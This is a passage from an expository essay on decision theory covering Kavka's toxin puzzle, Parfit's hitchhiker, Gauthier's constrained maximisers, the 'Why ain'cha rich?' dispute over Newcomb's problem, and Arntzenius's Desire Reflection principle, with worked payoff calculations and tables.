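For the same reason, a private resolution may not be enough. If Column resolves to play No-U and Row doesn't realise it, she plays D and he gets 1, his worst result. Yudkowsky points out that Column should resolve to play No-U only if Row plays No-D, so that he gets 2 at worst. If Row assigns probability p to his keeping this resolution, No-D is worth 4p + (1 − p) to her and D is worth 2, so she should play No-D when p is above 1/3.

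McClennen's *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* applies the point to a whole society's rules. On the standard theory of choice, a rule is only a rough guide that people will ignore when it suits them, so they have to rely on precommitments and threats. McClennen considers this second best, because such methods use scarce resources and still bring people's choices only partly into line with the rules. A resolute Column would save the 0.2, provided Row could tell he was resolute.

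### The toxin puzzle

Suppose a machine could read an agent's intentions perfectly, so she had no trouble convincing anyone of them. Kavka (1983) argues in *The Toxin Puzzle* that she might still be unable to commit herself.

A billionaire offers a woman $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention at midnight. If she passes, the money will be in her account by ten in the morning, hours before she is due to drink. She may then change her mind about drinking and still keep the money.

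She would gladly be ill for a day in return for $1 million. But she can see that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking will only make her ill. If she plans to form the intention tonight and drop it tomorrow, she does not really intend to drink. She could give herself a new reason to drink, for instance by agreeing to forfeit her fortune to a political party she hates if she doesn't drink, but the contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hypnosis and deliberately forgetting the facts.

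Kavka attributes her difficulty to the nature of intentions, which he thinks are dispositions to act, based on reasons for the act itself. The money gives her a strong reason to *intend* to drink, but she has no reason to *drink*. If an intention were an order she gave herself, she could give it at midnight and collect the money. He compares intention with belief, since people cannot believe something just because they would like to.

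A resolute chooser might be able to win the money if settling on a plan gave her a reason to carry it out. She would then be ill the next day. Kavka briefly considers people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise to themselves. He allows that such a promise could help them, but he calls them strange and stipulates that the woman is not one of them.

The puzzle still arises if the scanner is imperfect. Wapner (2024) considers a version in which the woman states her intention and takes a lie-detector test, and puts the accuracy of current tests at 70 to 80%. Suppose the test is right 75% of the time, whether or not she is lying. She then has a 75% chance of the million if she sincerely says she intends to drink, and a 25% chance if she is lying. Before the test, the intention is therefore worth $500,000 to her, minus the value she places on avoiding the illness, but drinking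 still gains her nothing afterwards.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a case in which an agent's prudence harms her. Her car breaks down in a desert at midnight. She stops the only other driver for miles and offers him a large reward to take her home, where she will be able to pay. But she never does what she believes will be worse for her, and she can't lie convincingly, because a blush or her tone of voice always gives her away. Once she is home, paying him would be worse for her than not paying. She knows that she wouldn't pay and can't hide this from him, so he leaves her in the desert all night.

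Parfit argues that she can't simply decide to keep her promise, even though that decision would get her home, because she can't decide to do something she knows she won't do. To make the decision, she would have to believe that she will sometimes act against her own interests. Kavka makes a similar point about the toxin.

Later versions of the case have higher stakes. In the online article *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the ride saves the traveller's life, which she values at $1,000,000, and the reward is $1,000. A follower of CDT dies in the desert because she knows that she would not pay, and the driver can see this in her face. According to the article, the driver only needs to be fairly good at reading faces.

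Suppose the driver judges correctly with probability a, whichever kind of person he meets, and gives a lift only to those he expects to pay. A traveller who would pay gets a × $999,000 on average, and one who wouldn't gets (1 − a) × $1,000,000. The first does better if a is above about 0.50025. So being the kind of person who pays has a large expected value even if the driver does only slightly better than chance. Paying after the rescue still costs the traveller $1,000.

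### Rational irrationality

Parfit used the hitchhiker case to examine the Self-interest Theory, on which a person's one supremely rational aim is that her life should go as well as possible for her. He calls a theory indirectly self-defeating for someone if trying to achieve the aims it gives her makes her achieve them less well. The Self-interest Theory is indirectly self-defeating for the hitchhiker, but Parfit denies that this refutes it.

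Parfit's first argument is that the theory does not fail in its own terms. It classes "never doing what is worse for oneself" as the supremely rational disposition, but that doesn't mean everyone ought to have it. According to the theory, the hitchhiker has most reason to do whatever would be best for her, which includes becoming trustworthy if she can. If she could change and does not, the bad result comes from not following the theory. Parfit compares her to a patient who dies because he refused to move to a healthier climate when his doctor told him to.

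A remaining worry is that a theory of rationality should not lead people to make themselves irrational. Parfit answers with the man who drugs himself to defeat a robber's threats. He thinks any plausible theory would count taking the drug as rational. It would also be irrational for the man to sober up while the robber is still in the house, yet what he does under the drug is irrational. So it can be rational to acquire a motive and irrational to lose it, even when acting on it is irrational, which Parfit calls "rational irrationality."

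He also gives a more ordinary example. Kate is a writer whose strongest desire is to write the best books she can. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also drives her to work until she collapses and becomes depressed. If she cared less about her books, she would work less hard, but she would be bored and less happy overall. When she overworks, she thinks her act is irrational but doesn't consider herself irrational, because it would be irrational for her to get rid of the desire behind it.

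Parfit thinks an acceptable theory can imply that some people cannot avoid acting irrationally. In the robbery case, the man acts irrationally if he refuses the drug, and if he takes it, he will act irrationally afterwards. Parfit thinks this case also answers the objection that a theory cannot demand the impossible, and that Kate cannot both keep the best motives and never act irrationally.

If Parfit is right, a theory can fail the test of reflective consistency and still be correct about which acts are rational. A follower of the Self-interest Theory who is about to need a lift would want to be disposed to pay for it, but that has no bearing on whether she should pay once she is home.

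### When conditional cooperators do better

David Gauthier drew a different conclusion from similar cases. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever is best for herself, given what she expects others to do. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when she could gain by cheating them, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser.

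Suppose members of a large population meet in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses R for each player's payoff if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The order from best to worst is T, R, P, S. This order is enough to create the dilemma, but comparing the two dispositions also requires knowing the sizes of the payoffs.

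Let c be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability m, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, there is a probability e that she mistakes him for a constrained maximiser and he exploits her. Otherwise both defect. Two straightforward maximisers always defect.

Everyone can count on P as a baseline. A constrained maximiser gains R − P when she cooperates with another, and loses P − S when someone exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains T − P whenever he exploits someone. Their average payoffs are:

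Constrained: P + c × m × (R − P) − (1 − c) × e × (P − S)

Straightforward: P + c × e × (T − P)

The constrained maximiser does better if the first is larger than the second. Cancelling P and dividing through by c × e × (R − P) gives

m/e > (T − P)/(R − P) + [(1 − c)/c] × (P − S)/(R − P)

The left side is how often constrained maximisers succeed in cooperating, relative to how often others exploit them. The first term on the right reflects the temptation to exploit, and the second reflects the danger of meeting exploiters, which is larger when constrained maximisers are rare.

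If T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the condition becomes m/e > 1 + 1/c. If m = 0.8 and e = 0.2, then m/e = 4, and constrained maximisers do better if they make up more than a third of the population.

| Share of constrained maximisers | Constrained average | Straightforward average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| 1/2 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| 3/4 | 1.55 | 1.30 |

If half the population is constrained, for example, a constrained maximiser gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 1.3, and a straightforward one gets 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If e were zero, constrained maximisers would do better in any population where they sometimes recognised each other. Programs that can read each other's code might bring e close to zero.

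Whether the constrained disposition benefits an agent depends on how well people can read one another and on how many others share it. Parfit objected that it would be better to look trustworthy while remaining a straightforward maximizer. Gauthier replied that people are too *translucent* for that, because others can often, though not always, see what they really intend. He later dropped this claim and argued that being able to promise sincerely is worth more than the chances to cheat that one gives up. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) asks what sincerity would add if one could get away with insincerity. He suggests peace of mind and a good conscience, but doubts that these would be enough for Gauthier's argument.

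### From a rational disposition to a rational act

The inequality compares dispositions, but Gauthier also draws a conclusion about acts. He holds that if a disposition is the best one for a person to have, it is rational for her to act on it, even when the act is worse for her. On this view, it is rational for the hitchhiker to pay. Parfit accepts that it may be rational to acquire such a disposition, but denies that this makes the act rational.

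He tests the step with an example about threats. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One keeps trying to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. She protects herself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. This is reasonable, since he can see that threatening her is now pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If it is rational to act on a disposition that one had good reason to acquire, she should refuse and die.

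Gauthier at first accepted this. He later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. Parfit then adds that ignoring threats once saved her life, so that she has gained from the disposition overall, and that rescuers have just landed on the beach. Under Gauthier's revised rule, she should still refuse to hand over the coconut, even though she could soon be free if she handed it over. Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that a disposition be making her life go better now, but that would undermine his case for keeping promises.

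| Acting on a disposition is rational if the agent has reason to believe that ... | Does this support ignoring the fatal threat? | Does this support paying the driver once home? |
|---|---|---|
| she would gain by acquiring it, when she acquired it | Yes | Yes |
| she has gained overall by acquiring it | Yes, if it once saved her life | Yes |
| she is gaining by having it now | No | No, unless another deal depends on it |

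No rule in the table both supports paying the driver and always allows the woman on the island to give up the coconut. Parfit thinks the idea of being true to a commitment has some appeal for promises, but he sees no reason why anyone should die for a disposition just because it was once useful.

Gauthier claimed that the drugged man's acts during the robbery were rational because his raving convinced the robber that threats were useless. Parfit changed the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man now burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and this does nothing to protect him. On Gauthier's view the act is still rational, because it comes from a state that is good for him to be in. Gauthier replied that "rationality" was a technical term in both their inquiries, so intuitions about the word could not settle the question. Parfit answered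 that he was using the word in its ordinary sense, and that Gauthier could not correct ordinary ideas about rationality while merely stipulating a new meaning.

Kavka's puzzle suggests another way to defend Gauthier. If people cannot intend to do what they think irrational, the hitchhiker may need to believe that paying is rational before she can sincerely promise to pay. The belief would then be good for her, but Parfit replies that this wouldn't make it true. Gauthier himself imagines a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and agrees that the rewards wouldn't make the beliefs true.

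Gauthier's other argument comes from a debate about nuclear deterrence. David Lewis had held that it could be rational to intend to retaliate, in order to prevent an attack, but irrational to retaliate if the attack came. Gauthier objected that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy's success requires only the intention or disposition. He regards the acts that follow as unwelcome side effects, and argues that someone can accept a policy with such effects without thinking the acts are rational.

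In the hitchhiker's case, this reply relies on treating the rescue as already settled when she decides whether to pay. Paying is worse for her than being home and keeping the money, but being a person who pays is better for her than being a person who doesn't. Parfit judges the act by the first comparison and Gauthier by the second. Two-boxers and one-boxers disagree in much the same way about whether to hold the contents of the opaque box fixed.

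## Does ending up poorer show that a theory is wrong?

Two-boxers predictably end up with less money than one-boxers in Newcomb's problem, and many one-boxers take this as evidence that causal decision theory gives bad advice. Their argument is known as "Why ain'cha rich?", a taunt that David Lewis used as the title of a 1981 article. Both sides agree that one-boxers end up with more money, but they disagree about whose winnings it is fair to compare.

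### The disputed premise

The argument has three premises:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers foreseeably end up richer, on average, than two-boxers.
2. Both groups want only money.
3. If everyone wants the same thing, the rational option is the one whose takers foreseeably get more of it on average.

It follows that one-boxing is rational. The predictor's accuracy guarantees the gap in winnings, and everyone in the story wants money by stipulation, so the dispute is about premise 3.

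In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells points out that one defence of this premise begs the question. An option's expected return is just the value the evidential formula assigns to it, so anyone who equates rational choice with the highest expected return has already assumed EDT. Wells thinks one-boxers should argue instead that the best explanation of the gap is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT does not.

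Two-boxers say the gap exists because the predictor rewards people for being irrational, and does so before they choose. On this view, one-boxers are rich because they found a full box, and they would have been $1,000 richer if they had taken both. Wells credits this explanation to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave it in 1978, and says that Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed it.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, quotes Joyce's 1999 version of the problem. On a Monday, a rich psychologist stops someone on her way to the bank and offers her a $1,000 bill. The previous Friday, he paid $1,000,000 into her account if he expected her to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected her to accept. Her choice can't change what he paid in, so accepting the bill leaves her $1,000 richer than refusing it would. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal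 Decision Theorists*, summarise Joyce's reply as saying that CDT makes the best of the situation and EDT does not.

Wells supports the reply with a case in which the argument would persuade nobody. An observer fills the opaque box if he judges that the agent has blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers get rich because of their eye colour, and each of them gives up $1,000 by not taking both boxes. Even a follower of EDT would take both boxes here, since she already knows her eye colour and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Wells sees no relevant difference if the predictor instead scans people's brains for a neural property that most one-boxers have.

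The cases differ in at least one way, because a green-eyed woman who started taking one box would only lose money, whereas a two-boxer who became a one-boxer before the brain scan would probably get the million. Two-boxers can reply that the benefit of switching before the scan has no bearing on what to do after it, which is also what they say about binding oneself before the forecast.

### Richer than whom?

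Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers face a predictor who is right about 90% of each group.

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 90 people get $1,000,000 | 10 people get $1,001,000 |
| Opaque box empty | 10 people get $0 | 90 people get $1,000 |
| Average | $900,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxers are $1,000 ahead among people with a full box and also among people with an empty box. But they are $799,000 behind overall, because most of them had an empty box. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

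The taunt compares people across all situations, using the bottom row. Gibbard, Harper and Lewis say that this row mostly reflects who got the full boxes. Joyce's reply compares people who face the same contents, using the upper rows. Choosing between these comparisons requires deciding whether to hold the contents of the box fixed when judging an act, which is what EDT and CDT disagree about.

Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue. Erica, a one-boxer, says that long-run riches are evidence of rationality when people repeatedly face the same choice and choose the same way each time. Chloe, a two-boxer, objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities. When Erica asks which comparison would be fair, Chloe ends up repeating familiar formulations of CDT. Bales (2018) concludes in *Richness and rationality* that the argument ends in deadlock,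 and that a newer variant by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden does not break it.

Lewis looked for a case that would let two-boxers return the taunt, and concluded that there was none. Suppose a follower of EDT is certain that if she chooses a particular option, a rich reward is already in place for her. EDT counts this in the option's favour, so she takes it. She therefore never knowingly chooses the option without the reward, as two-boxers do.

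### Did the two-boxer have a chance at the million?

Joyce's reply assumes that someone who found an empty box never had an opportunity to get the million. Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls this the opportunity defence and attacks it with a case adapted from Harry Frankfurt's work on free will. In Frankfurt's example, Black wants Jones to do something and will step in if Jones is about to do anything else. Jones does it of his own accord, so Black never acts, but Frankfurt holds that Jones still could not have done otherwise.

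In Ahmed's example, Jones faces a machine with two buttons. Button O pays $1,000 and button M pays nothing. A chip in his brain can detect a pattern that always appears a few seconds before he decides to press M, but the pattern can also appear before he presses O. If the chip detects the pattern, Black reprograms the machine so that either button pays an extra $1,000,000. Jones knows all this. The pattern never appears, so he gets only $1,000 when he presses O.

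This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M amounts to one-boxing. O always pays $1,000 more, yet everyone who presses M gets the million. Ahmed argues that Jones had an opportunity to get the million. Jones had an opportunity to press M, because nobody was stopping him, and Black had made sure that he had no opportunity to press M without getting the million.

As Ahmed says, the argument applies only to people who agree that Black's readiness to step in removes opportunities in Frankfurt's example. A two-boxer could also object that Jones had no opportunity to press M at that moment, because the pattern was missing from his brain. Whether he had one depends on whether his brain state counts as fixed, much as the original dispute depends on whether the box's contents count as fixed.

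### A two-boxer changes his mind

Some causal decision theorists have felt uneasy about the reply. Spohn writes in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* that he had been a committed two-boxer since 1976, but that the reply had come to sound self-pitying to him. He thought it "must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality."

Spohn argues that CDT itself recommends one-boxing if the agent includes her own decision in the causal picture. A smoker whose desire to smoke merely shares a cause with cancer, as in the lesion case, has no reason to abstain. But if the desire itself caused cancer, by some route other than smoking, she would do better not to have it, and so not to smoke. Spohn thinks the agent's decision in Newcomb's problem similarly causes both her act and the prediction, so deciding on one box helps to bring about the million.

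One objection is that she may first hear of the problem when the boxes are already in front of her. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and discovers this when she deliberates. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. *When to take one box, when to take two* objects that people can reconsider a view they held and reach quite a different one.

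That 2026 analysis nevertheless agrees that CDT sometimes recommends one-boxing. It argues for taking both boxes when the predictor relies on statistical patterns and is only moderately accurate. But it also argues that a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate the person's thoughts. On a functionalist view of consciousness, the simulation would be conscious too, and the person choosing couldn't tell whether she was the simulation or the original. Her choice might therefore cause the predictor to fill the box, so CDT tells her to take only that box.

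This would weaken the taunt where it seems strongest. At 51% accuracy, one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000, a fairly small gap. A gap close to $1,000,000 requires a near-perfect predictor, and if the analysis is right, followers of CDT would then one-box too. The argument depends on the functionalist view, and some will say that a person who might be the simulation no longer faces Newcomb's problem.

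### Testing acts and testing whole theories

Greene also denies that one-boxers' greater wealth vindicates EDT, but on the ground that EDT's success doesn't generalise. If both boxes are transparent, the agent sees whether the million is there before she chooses. A follower of EDT then takes both boxes, because she can already see what they contain and her choice gives her no further evidence about it. An accurate predictor will have foreseen this and left the million out. People who would take one box even after looking tend to find the million there.

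Greene calls a theory *success-first* if it aims to tie rationality more closely to success, which here means making its users rich in both versions of the problem. He counts Gauthier's and McClennen's theories as success-first, along with one by Christopher Meacham. Meacham holds that if we expect one theory's users to be generally richer than another's, this is a reason to favour the first theory, though not a conclusive one.

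Greene justifies the standard by comparing decision theorists to pharmacologists, who test a drug by varying the treatment and controlling for everything else. Decision theorists use thought experiments instead of trials, but they also have to choose what to vary.

| What the experiment varies | Treatment of the prediction | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act, to find what it causes | Held fixed | Take both | Take both |
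| The act, to find what it is evidence for | Free to vary with the act, unless the agent can see the contents | Take one | Take both |
| The agent's whole decision theory | Free to vary with the theory | Take one | Take one |

An agent's theory helps cause the prediction, so the last row also describes a causal experiment. Greene concludes that one can accept the causal account of expected utility and still favour one-boxing, as long as one evaluates theories rather than acts.

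Ahmed answers the transparent case by taking "foreseeable" to mean foreseeable on the agent's own evidence. If she can see that the million is missing, she can't foresee getting it, whatever she does, so a follower of EDT doesn't foreseeably do worse by taking both boxes. Wolfgang Schwarz asks why we should judge a decision rule by that sense of the word. Success-first theorists would judge it from the standpoint of someone who hasn't yet looked in the boxes.

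Parfit's objection to Gauthier also applies to Greene's standard, since testing whole theories shows only which theory is beneficial to have. The result also depends on which problems the test includes. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that any theory will lose to a rival in a problem that rewards people just for using the rival, so a success-first theorist has to say which problems are fair.

### A game with equal opportunities

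Wells thinks wealth is sometimes relevant. Suppose a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. Dudley buys the box for $3,000 each month, while Watson takes it for free. Dudley loses $2,000 a month on average and Watson gains $1,000. They had the same chances, and Dudley is poorer because he chose badly.

Lewis had given up on finding a fair case of this sort in which followers of EDT end up poorer. Frank Arntzenius later proposed one with bets on baseball games, but Wells, like several others, thinks it fails. Wells builds his own by adding a predictor and a light to the coin toss. After the coin toss determines what is in the box, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box and sets the light.

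| | Predictor expects her to take it free | Predictor expects her to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | Another coin toss sets the light |
| Bill in the box | Another coin toss sets the light | Light off |

The agent may look at the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, her evidential expected values, leaving out the fee, are:

| | Buy for $3,000 | Take free |
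|---|---|---|
| Without looking | −$2,000 | +$1,000 |
| Light on | +$3,000 | +$2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If the light is on and she buys, the box must contain the cheque, since a bill and a predicted purchase always turn the light off, so she is certain to gain $3,000. If she takes the box free with the light on, the chance of a cheque is only 2/3, so that option is worth 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. Similar reasoning favours buying when the light is off. Wells shows that the ranking stays the same if the predictor is 99% reliable.

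A follower of EDT therefore knows that if she looks, she will buy the box whatever she sees and lose $2,000 on average. So she pays the fee instead, takes the box free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT reasons that buying would leave him $3,000 worse off whatever the box contains, so he keeps his money, takes the box free and gains $1,000 on average.

Buying looks better whether the light is on or off but worse overall, because someone who will buy sees the light off three times in four, while someone who will take the box for free sees it off only one time in four. Newcomb's problem has a similar reversal, but this one hurts the follower of EDT. A fair coin, not the forecast, determines the contents, so the follower of CDT does better both on average and among people whose boxes have the same contents. Wells concludes that EDT gives irrational advice.

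One reply is that she loses only because she can't bind herself in advance to leave the fee unpaid and take the box for free. Wells answers that the follower of CDT can't bind himself either and still does better, so this shared inability can't explain why she does worse.

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that Wells has described any decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. He derives four possible problems from Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also offers a case in which followers of CDT end up worse off than followers of EDT who have the same opportunities.

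As Weatherson (2024) explains in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Ahmed's main complaint about Wells's argument is that it doesn't compare like with like. At the outset, one agent knows that she will use EDT later and the other knows that he will use CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen if they look. Weatherson replies that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where the follower of CDT expects an empty box and the follower of EDT expects a full one. If Ahmed's complaint rules out Wells's argument, it also rules out the original "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against CDT.

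### A prize that changes the winner

Weatherson adds a case designed to avoid Ahmed's complaint. Chooser sees how a fair coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". Demon, who has already predicted what Chooser would announce after heads and after tails, hears the announcement and tries to guess the coin. Chooser's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
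| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone announces Up, so the theories differ only about what to announce after tails. If Demon expects Up after tails as well, the announcement carries no information, so Demon guesses at random and Up is worth an average of 34. If Demon expects Down after tails and hears Down, Demon guesses correctly and Chooser gets 44. EDT recommends Down because 44 is more than 34.

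Causal theories differ here in what they recommend, because neither announcement is better under both of Demon's possible predictions. Up yields 34 or 40 depending on the prediction, and Down yields 22 or 44. A theory that Gallow defends recommends Up because its two payoffs have the larger total, 74 against 66.

A follower of EDT who announces Down after tails lets Demon infer how the coin landed every time. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. A follower of Gallow's theory always announces Up, so all four Up payoffs are equally likely and she averages 127. Before they choose, both have the same beliefs about the tails case, so those beliefs can't explain the difference in their averages.

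Weatherson does not conclude that Gallow's theory is correct. If the 400 payoff were any positive number below 60, both theories would recommend the same announcements as before, but EDT would have the higher average. That payoff arises only after heads, where the theories agree, so which theory has the higher average can depend on a number that is irrelevant, under both theories, to the choice on which they differ. This happens because both theories base the choice after tails only on what can still happen, as Hammond's conditions require. Someone who chose a whole plan before the coin toss would take the 400 into account.

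Weatherson thinks that followers of EDT therefore can't coherently use the riches argument against CDT. He leaves open whether people who reject Hammond's kind of consequentialism can use it.

### From winnings to the agent's own preferences

On its own, outperformance shows which theory is more profitable to have in a given set of problems. When everyone agrees that the people being compared had the same opportunities, it can also show that someone chose badly, as it does with Dudley. In Newcomb's problem, the two sides can't agree on whether the opportunities were the same until they settle whether to hold the contents of the box fixed.

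Many theorists have therefore asked instead whether the agent herself would want to choose by another theory. A two-boxer can dismiss a stranger's riches as a reward for irrationality, but he can less easily dismiss his own wish to be different. *Newcomb University* lists two replies open to causal decision theorists when an agent's choices seem to leave her worse off. One is that only poor outcomes were available to her. The other is that anyone who expects many such situations would benefit from becoming a different sort of person, which concedes that, by her own standards, she may be better off not following CDT.

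Wells distinguishes two kinds of envy. The follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem envies the one-boxer's full box but doesn't wish he had made her choice. In the coin-toss game, the follower of EDT envies the CDT follower's choices. EDT would recommend that she ensure she followed CDT throughout the game if she could, so EDT is not what Brian Skyrms calls *self-recommending* in this game. Wells allows that a good theory might fail this test if the agent expects to become irrational, lose information or change her values, but the follower of EDT expects none of these in his game.

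## Foreseeable regret in evidential decision theory

In Wells's coin-toss game, a follower of EDT pays $2,000 not to look at a light, because she knows that whatever it shows, she will then make a choice she now thinks is bad. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) had already based a general objection to EDT on the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions.

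### Desire Reflection

Bas van Fraassen had proposed a similar rule for beliefs. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that tomorrow's forecast will make her 90% confident of rain on Saturday and an even chance that it will make her 50% confident. Then she should be 70% confident now. Arntzenius's principle of *Desire Reflection* applies this rule to how much an agent wants something. If D is the desirability of an option and E is an average weighted by her present credences, the principle is

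D_now(X) = E_now[D_later(X)]

Someone can satisfy this even if she knows that her tastes will change. She may like bananas better today and oranges better tomorrow, as long as she already wants an orange for tomorrow's lunch.

Arntzenius needs only a weaker version, which forbids a mismatch that comes purely from learning. To support it, he imagines a friend who shares the agent's initial beliefs and values and then learns something new. The friend is not allowed to tell her what he learned, but he can advise her how to act. Surely she should take his advice, and her better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend.

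To show that EDT violates even the weaker principle, Arntzenius uses a small version of Newcomb's problem with a sure $1, a possible $10 and a predictor who is right 90% of the time. Mary types her choice into a computer. Before the choice is carried out, she sees what the boxes contain, but by then she is no longer certain what she typed. At the start, one-boxing is worth 0.9 × $10 = $9 to her, and two-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. If she later sees the $10, she will value one-boxing at $10 and two-boxing at $11. If she sees an empty box, the values will be $0 and $1. So she knows from the start that she will end up hoping she typed "both".

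Suppose Mary begins undecided, with a credence of 1/2 in each choice. She then has an even chance of seeing the $10, and the two theories give these values:

| | EDT, now | EDT, expected later | CDT, now | CDT, expected later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $9 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Both boxes | $2 | $6 | $6 | $6 |

CDT satisfies the principle because it weights the possible contents of the box by their unconditional probabilities, and the agent's present credence that the box is full equals the average credence she expects to have later. EDT weights the contents by their probabilities conditional on each act, and her present conditional probabilities need not equal the average of those she expects to have later.

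One might object that Mary has already chosen by the time she looks, so it makes no sense to assign expected utilities to her options. Arntzenius replies that the formula still gives values for them, and that in some similar cases the agent gets the evidence before acting.

### A winner who hopes she had no ticket

Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that rationality requires Desire Reflection in this form. In his article *Desire Reflection*, Mary can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she has a 0.0001 chance of winning even without a ticket. She should clearly buy one. Later she has forgotten whether she did, and she learns only whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she now hopes she didn't buy a ticket, because she would then be $1 better off. She could foresee this when she bought the ticket, and Schwarz can find no mistake in her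 reasoning.

He instead accepts the principle that an agent who supposes she will later value an option at x should, under that supposition, value it at x now. Mary satisfies this principle because she will value having no ticket at $1,000 only if she wins, and she already values winning without a ticket at $1,000.

A causal decision theorist can agree that Mary should buy the ticket and still keep Arntzenius's principle. By the causal formula, a winner who can't remember buying a ticket will conclude that she very probably did and would have lost without it, so she won't wish she had gone without one. But the lottery shows that a follower of EDT can violate the principle and still choose well. A convincing objection to EDT needs a case in which the foreseeable change of mind leads EDT's follower to do something that costs her money.

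### Yankees and Red Sox

Arntzenius's baseball example, which he aimed at the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, is meant to be such a case. Mary is sure that the Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. Before each game she must take one of two bets:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

Betting on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and betting on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But just before Mary bets, a perfect predictor of her choices and of the games tells her whether she will win her bet.

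If she hears that she will lose, she expects to lose $2 by betting on the Yankees and $1 by betting on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will win, she expects to win $1 by betting on the Yankees and $2 by betting on the Red Sox. She therefore bets on the Red Sox, the weaker team, every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game, whereas she would gain an average of 70 cents a game if she ignored the announcements and bet on the Yankees.

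Her reasoning resembles that of the student who decided not to study because, whether she passed or failed, she would be better off not having studied. EDT normally avoids this mistake because it lets the probability of winning vary with the bet. But the announcement fixes that probability at 0 or 1, so the bets then differ only in the size of their payoffs.

A follower of CDT who treats the result of the game as the relevant state still gives the Yankees a 90% chance, so he backs them. This assumes, as Arntzenius does in a footnote, that he has no credences about which bet he will place. If he were sure he would back the Yankees and then heard that he would lose, he would have to conclude that the Red Sox would win, and under CDT he should then switch his bet. *Decision and foreknowledge* notes that many philosophers have thought such advance knowledge poses a special threat to CDT, but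 the paper defends a version of CDT that can handle it.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, raise two objections. One is that the example is subtly incoherent, an objection that draws on Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe in backward causation. Once Mary hears that she will win, she must indeed hold the odd belief that whichever team she backs, the Yankees or the Red Sox, will win, although her bet has no influence on the game. The online post *Oracle predictions don’t apply to non-existent worlds* disputes this step for the reason its title gives.

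Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages over the wrong set of bets. He counts every game, but Mary chooses after hearing an announcement. One way to develop the objection is to compare only games with the same announcement:

| | Told she will win | Told she will lose | Average over all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always backs the Yankees | +$1, in 90% of games | −$2, in 10% of games | +$0.70 |
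| Always backs the Red Sox | +$2, in 10% of games | −$1, in 90% of games | −$0.70 |

After either announcement, people who back the Red Sox do $1 better. They end up poorer overall because they hear bad news nine times in ten. Two-boxers give the same kind of explanation for ending up poorer, so this reply is awkward for anyone who also uses the riches argument against CDT. An evidentialist can respond that Mary has heard the announcement, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem can't see into the opaque box.

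### Boxes with visible contents

In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent gets her evidence before she acts, and no announcement depends on her bet. Greene had noted that a follower of EDT takes both boxes after looking. Before looking, she would rather be someone who takes only one. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and puts $1 million in a box only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind if she sees both boxes full. Then, before looking, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to bind herself to take one box, as a follower of CDT would before the prediction in the original problem.

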